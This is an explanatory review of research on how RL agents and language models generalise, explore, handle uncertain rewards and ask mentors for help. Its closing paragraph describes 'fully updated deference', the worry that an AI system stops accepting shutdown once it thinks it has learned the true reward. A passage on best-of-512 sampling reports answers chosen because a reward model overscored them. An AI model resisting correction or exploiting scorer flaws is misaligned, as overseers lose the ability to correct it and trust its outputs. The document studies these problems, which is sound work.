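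Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four members on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels and five random seeds. They compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm, with its usual reward for randomness. LEEP scored higher on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty for disagreement did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. In Maze, so did a version of LEEP that averaged its members' probabilities.

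LEEP's policies have no memory, so they don't rule out options that have already failed. LEEP is closer to the square-root rule, but it measures uncertainty more crudely. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a few policies approximate the epistemic POMDP only roughly, and that the approximation may be difficult to scale up.

The members also learn from the same pool of levels, so they may share a mistake. If every training level in CoinRun has its coin at the right-hand end, all four policies will probably learn to run right. They would then agree when the coin moves, and nothing would prompt LEEP to explore. Langosco and colleagues found that agents with different random seeds made the same mistake, which supports this prediction. More generally, the guarantee about test performance depends on the prior including the right possibilities. In the guessing game, elimination finds the right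 label within three guesses however badly the agent has ranked the three labels, but not if the agent has ruled that label out.

### Better exploration, and what memory adds

Random moves explore a maze inefficiently, so in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) replaced them with a policy trained to visit as many different states as possible. Their agent, ExpGen, follows an ensemble of reward-trained policies when they agree and switches to the exploring policy when they don't. With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83 per cent of new mazes and 74 per cent of new Heist levels. The best earlier method solved 66 per cent of new mazes.

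The exploring policy worked nearly as well in new mazes as in the training mazes, with a gap of only 1.7 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent for a policy trained to reach the goal. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a route to a goal is easier to memorise than a habit of exploring. Unlike LEEP, ExpGen responds to disagreement by exploring purposefully, but this is because its designers added a separate reward for exploration.

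They also tested whether memory alone would help, using mazes with hidden walls and a hidden goal. An agent with memory could bump into walls, work out which training maze it was in, and follow the route it had learned. After training on 128 mazes, the agent solved 85 per cent of them but did about as badly as a random policy on new ones. An agent can therefore use memory to recognise old environments without learning to explore unfamiliar ones.

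Ensembles can also help without making an agent adapt to evidence from the current episode. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues trained several new networks to imitate a finished agent and averaged their outputs. The combined policy did better in new environments than the original agent. According to their theory, it did better because the networks learned to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how far a robot arm's starting position has been rotated around its target.

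In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of world models on a fixed set of recorded data. They then trained an agent with memory inside those models, so that it had to infer from experience which one it was in.

In a small test, the data covered only one of two options, which gave a reward half the time. The models' predictions for the other option varied widely. At test time, the agent tried the unknown option briefly and then kept to the better one. Common conservative methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty, and with a large enough penalty the agent never tried the unknown option. This got the conservative agent slightly more reward when the unknown option was worse, because it didn't use any tries on it, but much less than the exploring agent when the unknown option was better. Across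 33 larger datasets, Ni and colleagues' method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and set records on seven.

### How many environments are enough

Agents have more reason to use evidence from the current episode when memorising the training environments doesn't work. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) makes this point about robots that learn from a demonstration at the start of each task. If the scene already determines the right action in every training example, a robot can perform perfectly without using the demonstration. The review cites an experiment with 10,000 drawing demonstrations, in which more variety helped even though each task had fewer examples. The average error fell from 9.5 pixels with 500 tasks to 5.1 with 1,000 and 3.4 with 2,000.

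*Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can use its recent observations. It can recognise which training environment it is in, or it can learn the rules of a new one. Both methods need a long record of observations. If no training environment matches the new one, recognition leaves an error that never disappears. Training on more environments, and on simpler ones, favours learning, but with further training a model may go back to recognition as its stored knowledge becomes more accurate.

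*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found a similar division among networks trained on simple prediction tasks. Some behaved as if only the training tasks were possible, and others as if a new task could come from the whole range the training tasks were drawn from. Both behaviours fit Bayes' rule, but with different priors. An agent can therefore update correctly on what it observes and still fail in a new environment, if its prior includes only environments it has already met.

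With suitable training, a memory can greatly improve an agent's performance. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), agents playing a game called Key-to-Door succeeded in roughly 15 per cent of their first attempts. By their ninth attempt, they could use what they had learned about the layout and succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. A version without the memory stayed near its first-attempt rate.

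### Language models that repeat a wrong answer

Language models can repeat themselves in much the same way as the picture-guessing agent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model by reinforcement learning on maths questions, with one attempt at each. They then gave it five attempts and told it to try again after each mistake. In 70 per cent of the cases where it failed, it gave the same wrong answer all five times, even though its input, unlike the DQN agent's, included its earlier answers.

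Liu and colleagues then trained models by giving them several attempts at each question and only a "try again" message after a mistake. They gave less reward for later correct answers and penalised repetition. On questions like those used in training, this raised success within five attempts by 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points for all five models. The models had 1 to 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also varies the number of attempts, so that a model can learn to answer more carefully when it has only one.

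In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can reach the highest possible training reward without ever going back to correct itself. When they limited a model to very short responses, it learned to skip its reasoning and give only the final answer. It reached the same training accuracy as a model with room to reason, but did worse on new problems.

Their alternative, BARL, treats several candidate answers as hypotheses and gives less weight to those that conflict with the rewards received so far. They tested it on a toy task in which a network had to produce one symbol three times in a row. The symbol was 0 or 1 in training and 2 at test. A network trained in the ordinary way memorised 000 and 111 and did poorly on the new symbol. A network trained with BARL learned to try another triplet after a failure, so it could find 222. On maths benchmarks, average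 accuracy rose only from 58.4 to 60.3 per cent for one model and from 58.9 to 59.3 per cent for another.

The toy task also shows how much elimination depends on the starting hypotheses. BARL learned faster when Zhang and colleagues narrowed the hypotheses to 000, 111 and 222, which included the answer to the test. If the list had contained only 000 and 111, training would have given the network no reward for trying 222.

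## Tool-using transformers: how the timing of reward changes what they find out

Once the picture-guessing agent had memorised its training pictures, it gained no reward by changing its answer. Designers can avoid this by giving the agent new environments so often that memorising them doesn't help, and by leaving it in each one long enough to use what it finds out. An unexpected observation is then evidence about which environment the agent is in, and using that evidence increases its reward.

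### Learning to learn across many tasks

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called its hidden state from one step to the next. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a new environment at random, such as a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates.
2. Let the network play several episodes there. Its inputs include its last action and the reward that followed, and it keeps its hidden state between episodes.
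3. Add up the reward from all these episodes and adjust the weights to raise the total.
4. Clear the hidden state and draw another environment.

After training, the weights stay fixed and the network learns about each new environment through its hidden state. The objective contains no bonus for exploring, but *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent still needs to explore, because what it finds out early earns it reward in later episodes. Like the epistemic POMDP's objective, this one is an average over possible environments, but here the designers supply the environments.

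With five slot machines and ten pulls, the network earned 6.7 points on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method that is Bayes-optimal when the game never ends. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 439 points and the Gittins index earned 464. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, and it performed as well as the method did. So the network could represent the better strategy, but training it by reinforcement learning hadn't produced it.

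*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compared meta-trained networks with exact Bayes-optimal agents on 14 small prediction and slot-machine tasks. The two behaved almost identically, and the networks' hidden states corresponded closely to the statistics that a Bayes-optimal agent keeps, such as the number of wins and losses on each machine. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a limitation of Bayes-optimal agents, which act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain to be. They don't become more cautious just because they lack knowledge, and they need a different kind of training to do so.

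OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) trained a policy in a simulator that varied the size of the cube, friction, gravity and many other properties, and widened their ranges whenever the policy coped with the current ones. The researchers then fixed the policy's weights and ran 10,000 simulated trials, changing something after the tenth and thirtieth flips of the cube. When they picked new random values for the physics, the next flip took longer and failed more often, probably because the policy was still making movements that suited the old physics. Its performance recovered within a few flips.

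When the researchers disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually fell, but the hand never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was disabled from the start. The paper suggests that the hidden state may have already "locked-in" some information about a working hand. The researchers also trained a small network to read the hidden state of policies for a simpler task, turning a block. The network correctly predicted whether the block was larger than average 68 per cent of the time for the policy with the least varied training and 83 per cent for the one with the most varied, though the policies with more varied training had also trained for longer.

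### A hidden target and tools that cost something

In these experiments, the training reward covered everything the agent could achieve in an environment. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) asked what happens when the evidence stays the same but the reward arrives at a different time. They used transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

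The game is called Bayesian Tool Selection. The agent has to identify a hidden target from four possibilities, using six tools. Each tool returns one of three results, and the prompt gives the probability of each result for each target. At each step, the agent can call a tool and read the result, or answer and end the episode. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns δ^*C*, where *C* is the total cost of the calls and δ is a number between 0.96 and 0.995, so each call slightly reduces the reward.

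In training, the agent had a limited budget and could make at most two, three or four calls. Wu and colleagues drew new probabilities, costs and budgets for every task and shuffled the labels, so no memorised sequence of calls would work. One tool gives a noisy indication of which pair the target belongs to, and two others each distinguish the members of one pair. The first tool is useful largely because it indicates which of the other two to call next.

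### Planning ahead, and treating each query as the last

The best possible policy for this game is full planning, which Wu and colleagues call Bayes DP, for dynamic programming. It assigns a value to every action:

value of an answer = its current probability

value of a call = δ^cost × average, over possible results, of the best value available afterwards

"Afterwards" includes further calls. The knowledge gradient is a simpler policy that leaves them out:

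value of a call = δ^cost × average, over possible results, of the top answer's probability afterwards

It values each query as if the agent had to answer straight after it.

Suppose there are only two possible targets, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and each test gives the right result 65 per cent of the time. One test that points to A raises the probability of A to 0.81, and one that points to B lowers it to 0.56. A is the better answer either way, so a single test can't change the agent's answer and looks worthless. But two results in a row that point to B lower the probability of A to 0.40, and the agent should switch to B. This happens 21 per cent of the time, and switching then makes the agent right in 60 per cent of cases instead of 40. Two tests together therefore add about 4 percentage points of accuracy, before any penalty for running the tests.

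| Plan | Chance of a correct answer | Expected reward if each test costs 1 and δ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Test once, then answer | 0.700 | 0.686 |
| Test, and test again only if the result points to B | 0.741 | 0.721 |

The knowledge gradient values the first test at 0.686 and answering immediately at 0.700, so it answers. Full planning values the first test at 0.721, so it runs the test. If the knowledge gradient started with one result pointing to B, it would run the second test, which is worth 0.637 against 0.557 for stopping, but it never reaches that point because it skips the first test. If the rules allow only one test, both policies correctly answer immediately.

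*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* shows that the first measurement of an option can be worth less than later ones. An agent choosing among many identical options therefore often does better to ignore some of them than to measure each one a little.

On a sample of 256 of Wu and colleagues' tasks, full planning earned 0.770 on average and the knowledge gradient earned 0.716. The best plan with all calls fixed in advance earned 0.683.

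### What the transformers learned from each reward

Wu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch in four ways. The first used an outcome reward, given only for the final answer. The second used a one-step process reward, in which an automatic scorer rated each tool call by how much its result raised confidence, after allowing for the call's cost. Training credited each action only with its own score, not with anything that came later.

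In the two-target example, a simple version of that score is the change in the top answer's probability, with the later probability multiplied by δ. A first test that points to A scores +0.096 and one that points to B scores −0.154, for an average of −0.014. A result pointing to B is therefore penalized, even though it is the result that makes a second test worth running. The main experiment used a slightly different scorer, which gave a quarter of the weight to how concentrated the probabilities were overall and discounted each piece of evidence.

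A third group received an order-preserving process reward, which also scored every step but left the best actions unchanged. A fourth learned by imitating full planning. Wu and colleagues compared the transformers with the reference policies in 4,096 situations selected because the reference policies disagreed there. The distance in the table is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one policy's choices into the other's, from 0 for identical choices to 1 for no overlap. The last two columns cover 1,024 situations where the two reference policies have different best actions. All figures are averages over five seeds.

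| Training | Distance to full planning | Distance to knowledge gradient | Same top choice as full planning | Same top choice as knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.043 | 0.182 | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| One-step process reward | 0.219 | 0.047 | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Order-preserving process reward | 0.046 | 0.184 | 87.9% | 8.8% |
| Imitation of full planning | 0.018 | 0.214 | 93.4% | 4.3% |

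The transformers trained on the one-step reward interpreted the evidence about as well as those trained on outcome reward. A simple decoder could recover the correct target probabilities from the internal activity of both, with errors of 0.024 and 0.021 respectively. The two groups differed in how they used those probabilities. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of remaining calls from two to four without changing the evidence, the outcome-trained transformers moved 19 per cent of their probability to other actions, compared with 2 per cent for those trained on the one-step reward.

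Of the report's three candidate explanations of behaviour, this case supports the objective about as cleanly as a comparison among them allows, because the architecture, tasks and evidence were the same and the agents' uncertainty was nearly the same. But the setting favours that explanation. The test tasks came from much the same source as the training tasks, so the reward had scored the relevant behaviour many times, which it never did for the agent that ran past the coin. Full planning was also the closest match to the outcome-trained transformers among only a handful of candidate policies. A policy that looks only two calls ahead was not far behind, at a distance of 0.081 from them.

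### When a process reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Wu and colleagues also proved when step-by-step rewards are safe in this sense. Take any history, meaning everything the agent has seen so far. For each action, work out the highest total process reward the agent can expect from there on, and separately the highest expected outcome reward. The ordering condition is that

the best actions by process reward are all among the best actions by outcome reward, at every history.

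If the condition holds, every policy that is optimal for the process reward is also optimal for the outcome, because it chooses only outcome-optimal actions. If the condition fails at any history, some action there is best for the process reward but not for the outcome. A process-optimal policy can take that action, even if the action only ties with an outcome-optimal one under the process reward, so at least one process-optimal policy is not optimal for the outcome.

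The theorem comes close to restating what "optimal" means, but designers can use it to decide what to check. The step rewards needn't be similar in size to the final reward, as long as their totals are highest for the right action. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find an optimal policy.

One way to meet the condition is potential-based shaping. Give every history a number Φ, with Φ equal to zero once the episode is over, and at each step add Φ(after) − Φ(before) to the outcome reward. Over the rest of the episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

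total = outcome reward − Φ(now).

Every action available in the current state loses the same amount, so their ranking can't change. For Φ, Wu and colleagues used the agent's confidence, adjusted for cost, plus a small term that depended on its uncertainty and remaining resources. The transformers then received a reward at every step and still planned ahead, so the other group's short-sightedness did not come from rewarding the steps.

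To test the effect of credit directly, Wu and colleagues varied a discount γ, which sets how much of each later score counts towards the current action. They used the simple version of the score here. In the two-target example, the first test scores −0.014 on average. With probability 0.44 it leads to a second test, which adds 0.079 on average, so the first test's advantage over answering at once is

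−0.014 + 0.035γ.

Testing is better once γ exceeds about 0.4. At γ = 1 its advantage is 0.021, the gap between 0.721 and 0.700 in the earlier table. The trained transformers changed in the same way, though over a different range. The violations below are situations, out of 1,024, in which the process reward ranks a worse action equal to or above the best one.

| γ | Ordering violations | Same top choice as full planning | Same top choice as knowledge gradient | Average reward |
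|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 6.9% | 90.5% | 0.711 |
| 0.50 | 836 | 21.0% | 72.1% | 0.725 |
| 0.70 | 482 | 49.0% | 42.4% | 0.737 |
| 0.90 | 58 | 84.3% | 11.4% | 0.748 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 87.8% | 8.8% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0 | 87.9% | 8.8% | 0.750 |

In the larger set of 4,096 situations, which includes some very close decisions, the last violations disappeared only at γ = 0.99, but behaviour had stopped changing well before that. Even at γ = 1, where the objective exactly matches full planning, the transformers' choices differed from those of full planning about one time in eight. These differences come from imperfect training, as with the 50 slot machines.

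### The same game in words

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model. They described each tool on a "card" in ordinary sentences, with made-up names, and the model replied with a single letter for its action. After training on outcome reward, the model was closer to full planning (a distance of 0.131) than to the knowledge gradient (0.191). After training on the one-step process reward, it was closer to the knowledge gradient (0.114) than to full planning (0.268). The same was true with wordings it had never seen, where the distances to full planning and the knowledge gradient were 0.178 and 0.245 for outcome reward, and 0.277 and 0.153 for process reward. All distances are again averages over five seeds.

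The result is in the same direction as before, but the fit is looser. On familiar wordings, the outcome-trained model was almost as close to the policy that looks two calls ahead (0.155) as to full planning. The prompt also included the exact value of every probability, which a search engine or a test suite doesn't provide.

In a further test, Wu and colleagues shuffled the cards so that each tool had another tool's description. Rewards collapsed, and the model's behaviour was far from every reference policy, however it had been trained. This shows that the model had been using the cards. It also suggests that the model had not learned to treat a tool's results as evidence about its card, though they could change its estimate of the target. The cards had always been accurate in training, so checking a card against the results had never increased the reward.

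### Credit across attempts, and agents that stop asking

The timing of reward also affects language agents in less artificial tasks. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model up to three attempts at each task and credited earlier attempts with part of the reward from later ones. In Minesweeper, the model succeeded on the first attempt 44 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best model with ordinary training. Within three attempts, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the other model. It seems to have sacrificed some early success to gain information, as a planner would.

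Giving an attempt more credit for later rewards didn't always help. Passing 60 per cent of the reward from one attempt back to the one before worked best in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and in a shopping task, while about 90 per cent worked best in Minesweeper. The training also had the model write itself a reflection after each failure. When the model had only a record of its earlier moves, without the reflections, its success in Sokoban fell from 56 to 35 per cent, below the 44 per cent that ordinary training achieved.

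Some designers do reward single steps. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a search by how much the retrieved documents raise the model's confidence in the correct answer, compared with documents retrieved for other questions. Such a score can reward useless information, like the information-gain reward that favours opening the new door even on the last try. In the two-target example, a single test raises confidence in the true target by 0.03 on average, before costs, although its result can't change the answer.

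Rewarding only the outcome can also leave a model no better at gathering information. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to diagnose simulated patients by asking them questions. The model raised its score from 41 to 61 mainly by relying on the information it started with, and its questions didn't become more informative. When Zou and colleagues replaced every patient's reply with "Unknown", the score fell by 11 points before training and by only 5.5 after it.

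They attribute this to two problems that reinforce each other. A good question earns no extra reward if the model fails to use the reply, so training doesn't strengthen the habit of asking it. And a model that asks poor questions gets few useful replies to learn from. Wu and colleagues' transformers avoided these problems, perhaps because they trained on an enormous number of small tasks. An outcome reward automatically meets the ordering condition, but training can still stall far from the optimum. To address this, Zou and colleagues keep the outcome reward but shift credit within each episode towards questions that drew out new information and updates that used it. Across nine tasks, this raised final performance by up to 60 points.

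## Terrain the designer never mentioned: agents unsure of their reward

In the tool game, the outcome reward was correct for every situation the transformers could meet. But designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind, and the agent may later meet one to which that reward gives no sensible value. An agent can allow for this by treating the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted.

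*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. Her reward favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never thought of. Her reward therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight in. The reward itself is wrong for the new terrain, unlike in the gridworld with the moving bridge, where the reward was right but the policy failed to carry over.

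### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training setting. It works like this:

1. Give a prior probability to each possible true reward. Each one sets a value on every type of terrain.
2. For each possible true reward, work out how likely Alice would have been to write the reward she wrote.
3. Use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities.
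4. Plan a route using all the remaining possibilities.

The second step uses the rule

probability of writing a reward ∝ *e*^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training),

where β is higher for a better designer.

Suppose Alice could have written either of two rewards. One sends the training robot along a dirt path, and the other sends it along an otherwise equally good route that crosses four cells of grass. If each grass cell is really worth −0.2 and β is 5, she writes the first reward with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−4), or 98 per cent. If each is really worth +0.2, that probability is 2 per cent. A robot that starts with even odds on the two values and receives the first reward should therefore be 98 per cent sure that grass is bad.

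The training map has no lava, so neither reward leads the training robot over it. Alice would have been just as likely to write her reward whether lava was worth −10 or +10, so the robot keeps its initial probabilities for what lava is worth.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on maps they called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test map. In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. In another, it had two sensors whose readings matched throughout training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava. The robot using inverse reward design avoided it much more reliably and went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

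In the harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator and received 50 numbers describing each cell. When Alice's reward was calculated directly from those numbers, the robot avoided lava about as well as before. When the reward came from a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target.

### Why doubt alone does not make a robot careful

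Suppose the robot gets 20 points for reaching the target and loses 1 per step. The short route takes four steps and crosses one cell of lava, while the long route takes eight steps and avoids it. The robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. It can also ask Alice before choosing a route, but asking loses it 1 point.

| Plan | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
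|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | 6 | 16 | 26 | 16 | 6 |
| Go round | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ask, then choose | 11 | 15 | 25 | 17 | 11 |

If the robot can't ask, crossing the lava has the highest average reward. The average value of lava is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward behaves as if it were certain that lava is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note more generally that planning for the expected reward is equivalent to planning with the mean of the distribution. In their experiments, the robot avoided lava because it followed an extra rule, which was to choose the route with the best worst case among a sample of possible rewards.

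Being able to ask also changes the decision, even for a robot with no aversion to risk. Asking raises the average reward from 16 to 18 before subtracting the penalty for asking, so the robot should ask if that penalty is less than 2. This is the value of information from the two-door example, except that the information is about the reward instead of the world. But a robot that plans only for the worst case goes round without asking, because the worst answer would leave it with 11 instead of 12, so it never learns whether the new terrain was valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to fixing this.

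Even with the same beliefs, a robot that plans for the worst case can choose differently depending on what it compares its options with. Compared with going round, crossing the lava is worth −6, 4 or 14. The worst case is −6, so the robot goes round. If it uses crossing as the reference point instead, going round is worth 6, −4 or −14. The worst case is now −14, so the robot crosses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. A robot that compares everything with its starting position tends to stay put when it is very unsure, while one that compares everything with a typical training route tends to do what it did in training. The training route worked best in Lavaland, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. Staying put might be better where no safe route resembles those from training.

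### How much caution costs

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much reward agents lose by being cautious, using 100 random grids of 64 cells. The agents inferred the reward from five short expert demonstrations covering at most 25 cells. One set of policies maximised average reward over the reward functions that were still plausible, while the cautious set maximised the average over the worst tenth of those possibilities. The table compares two ways of inferring the reward, ValueWalk, which is slow but comes close to exact Bayesian inference, and QVIRL, a faster approximation. Scores are based on the true reward, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for the best policy.

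| Policy | True reward | Average over possible rewards | Worst tenth of possible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, maximising the average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, maximising the average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Caution helped little here. It improved the worst tenth by about 2 points with ValueWalk and by less than 1 point with QVIRL, and it lowered QVIRL's average by 17 points. These grids had ordinary variation in reward and nothing as bad as lava, so caution would probably help more where a mistake could be disastrous.

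The last row shows why a cautious agent can miss the best option. The best policy looks terrible to an agent that knows only the demonstrations, because the policy passes through cells that the expert never visited. The agent needs more evidence to learn that those cells are safe. Bajgar and colleagues also let agents choose where the expert should start the next demonstration. In a simulated moon landing, this worked substantially better than choosing starting points at random.

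The same problem arises when a language model's answers are scored by a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers are good. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter model write up to 512 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. With more answers to choose from, the one kept was more likely to be an unusual answer that the reward model had scored too highly. On school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent but fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers.

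Yu and colleagues then reversed the curiosity reward used by random network distillation. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted its prediction error from each answer's score:

cautious score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error.

With this penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1 per cent. On much harder questions of a different kind, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it worked best. Choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error scored 22.1 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for the combination and 1.7 per cent for the reward model alone.

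### A pessimist with a mentor

Alice forgot lava, and she could equally have forgotten something that she would struggle to describe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that avoids new kinds of disaster without a list of them. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a chosen share *s* of its belief, such as 95 per cent.
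2. It finds the policy with the best worst case among those models.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of its mentor from its beliefs, and estimates how much reward the mentor would get.
4. If the mentor's estimated reward exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

A purely pessimistic agent explores too little, like the robot that went round the lava without asking, so asking has to be a separate rule here.

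The main safety result concerns any event that has never happened before. Imagine a model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens, after which it gives zero reward for ever. As long as the event hasn't happened, no observation can count against this model without counting equally against the true one. If *s* is high enough, the model stays on the agent's list, so the worst case of causing the event is always zero. The agent then prefers another action or defers to the mentor. The probability that it never causes the event on its own is at least

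1 − (1 − *s*) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the probability that the agent first gave to the true world, and *c* is the probability of the gloomy model divided by *w*.

For example, suppose *w* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01. If *s* is 95 per cent, the formula gives no guarantee, but if *s* is 99.999 per cent, it guarantees at least 99 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, so that the agent's probability for the true world grows before the agent takes over.

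Provably, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its chance of deferring falls towards zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin and one of them earns twice as much, the agent comes to choose the better one more than half the time.

The guarantee has major drawbacks. The calculation is intractable for all but very simple sets of models, and the performance results don't show how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor. The guarantee also requires that the true world be among the agent's models and that the agent can compute whether the event has happened. Since the argument applies to any unprecedented event, the method also discourages good ones. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good, which is why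 their agent ignores the least probable models.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent needs to ask a mentor for help when some mistakes are permanent. It multiplies the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rounds, so a small constant risk isn't good enough. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in the absence of danger, the agent can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as the mentor. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), has the agent act as usual in states close to those where it has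 already asked a relevant question, and ask everywhere else.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

That rule needs a measure of closeness that detects the differences that matter. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for one in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They used CoinRun, where an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end runs past it when it is elsewhere. They trained a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

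They tried five signals based on the probabilities that the agent gave to its possible actions. Depending on the signal, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most probable action or of the action it had drawn was low, when the raw score behind either probability was low, or when the probabilities were spread too evenly. They set the thresholds from values recorded in training. The agent got more coins with each signal than it got alone, and none of the signals was clearly better than the others.

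But the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the far wall, and rarely when it met the coin. These signals measure doubt about the next action, so they can stay low while the agent pursues the wrong goal. An agent that has learned to run right has little doubt as it passes a coin. Its habit stops working only at the wall, where the level would have ended in training.

Trinh and colleagues therefore tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to enclose familiar data in a small sphere and scores new data by their distance from its centre. They applied it separately to the game image and to the agent's internal features. The version using internal features did better than the action signals, and the version using images did only slightly better. Asking at random moments, at the same overall rate, worked significantly better than the action signals and about as well as the anomaly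 detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking at random helped because many of the questions came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

To see how much room for improvement remained, they trained two controllers to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves, which a real deployment would rarely allow. The controller that saw the game image asked in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that saw only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Both controllers beat every other method and even the mentor playing alone.

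Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. They tested only one layer of the network, and the controller might have missed a weak representation, but their conclusion fits the earlier finding that the coin made no difference to the critic's estimates. Training didn't require the agent to represent the coin separately from the end of the level, so a method that relies on the agent's own features may have nothing to detect. The robot in Lavaland had an advantage because its list of possible rewards included some that made lava bad.

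A larger study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask across 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot arms. No method was best in more than 3 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 15 of the 19, controllers trained on the test tasks did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire easily usable information about its own uncertainty.

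They also found a way to tune the agent's asking rules before deployment. They trained a deliberately weak copy of the agent on fewer tasks and had the full agent act as the copy's mentor on the training tasks. Rules tuned this way did best in 14 of the 19 environments. But this method requires some idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, which designers may not have.

### When the doubt resolves in favour of the wrong reward

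Researchers who favour making AI systems uncertain about their reward hope this will also make them accept correction. If a system thinks people know more about the true reward than it does, it has a reason to let them switch it off. Critics object that this reason disappears once the system has learned all it expects to learn, a problem they call fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a challenge from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

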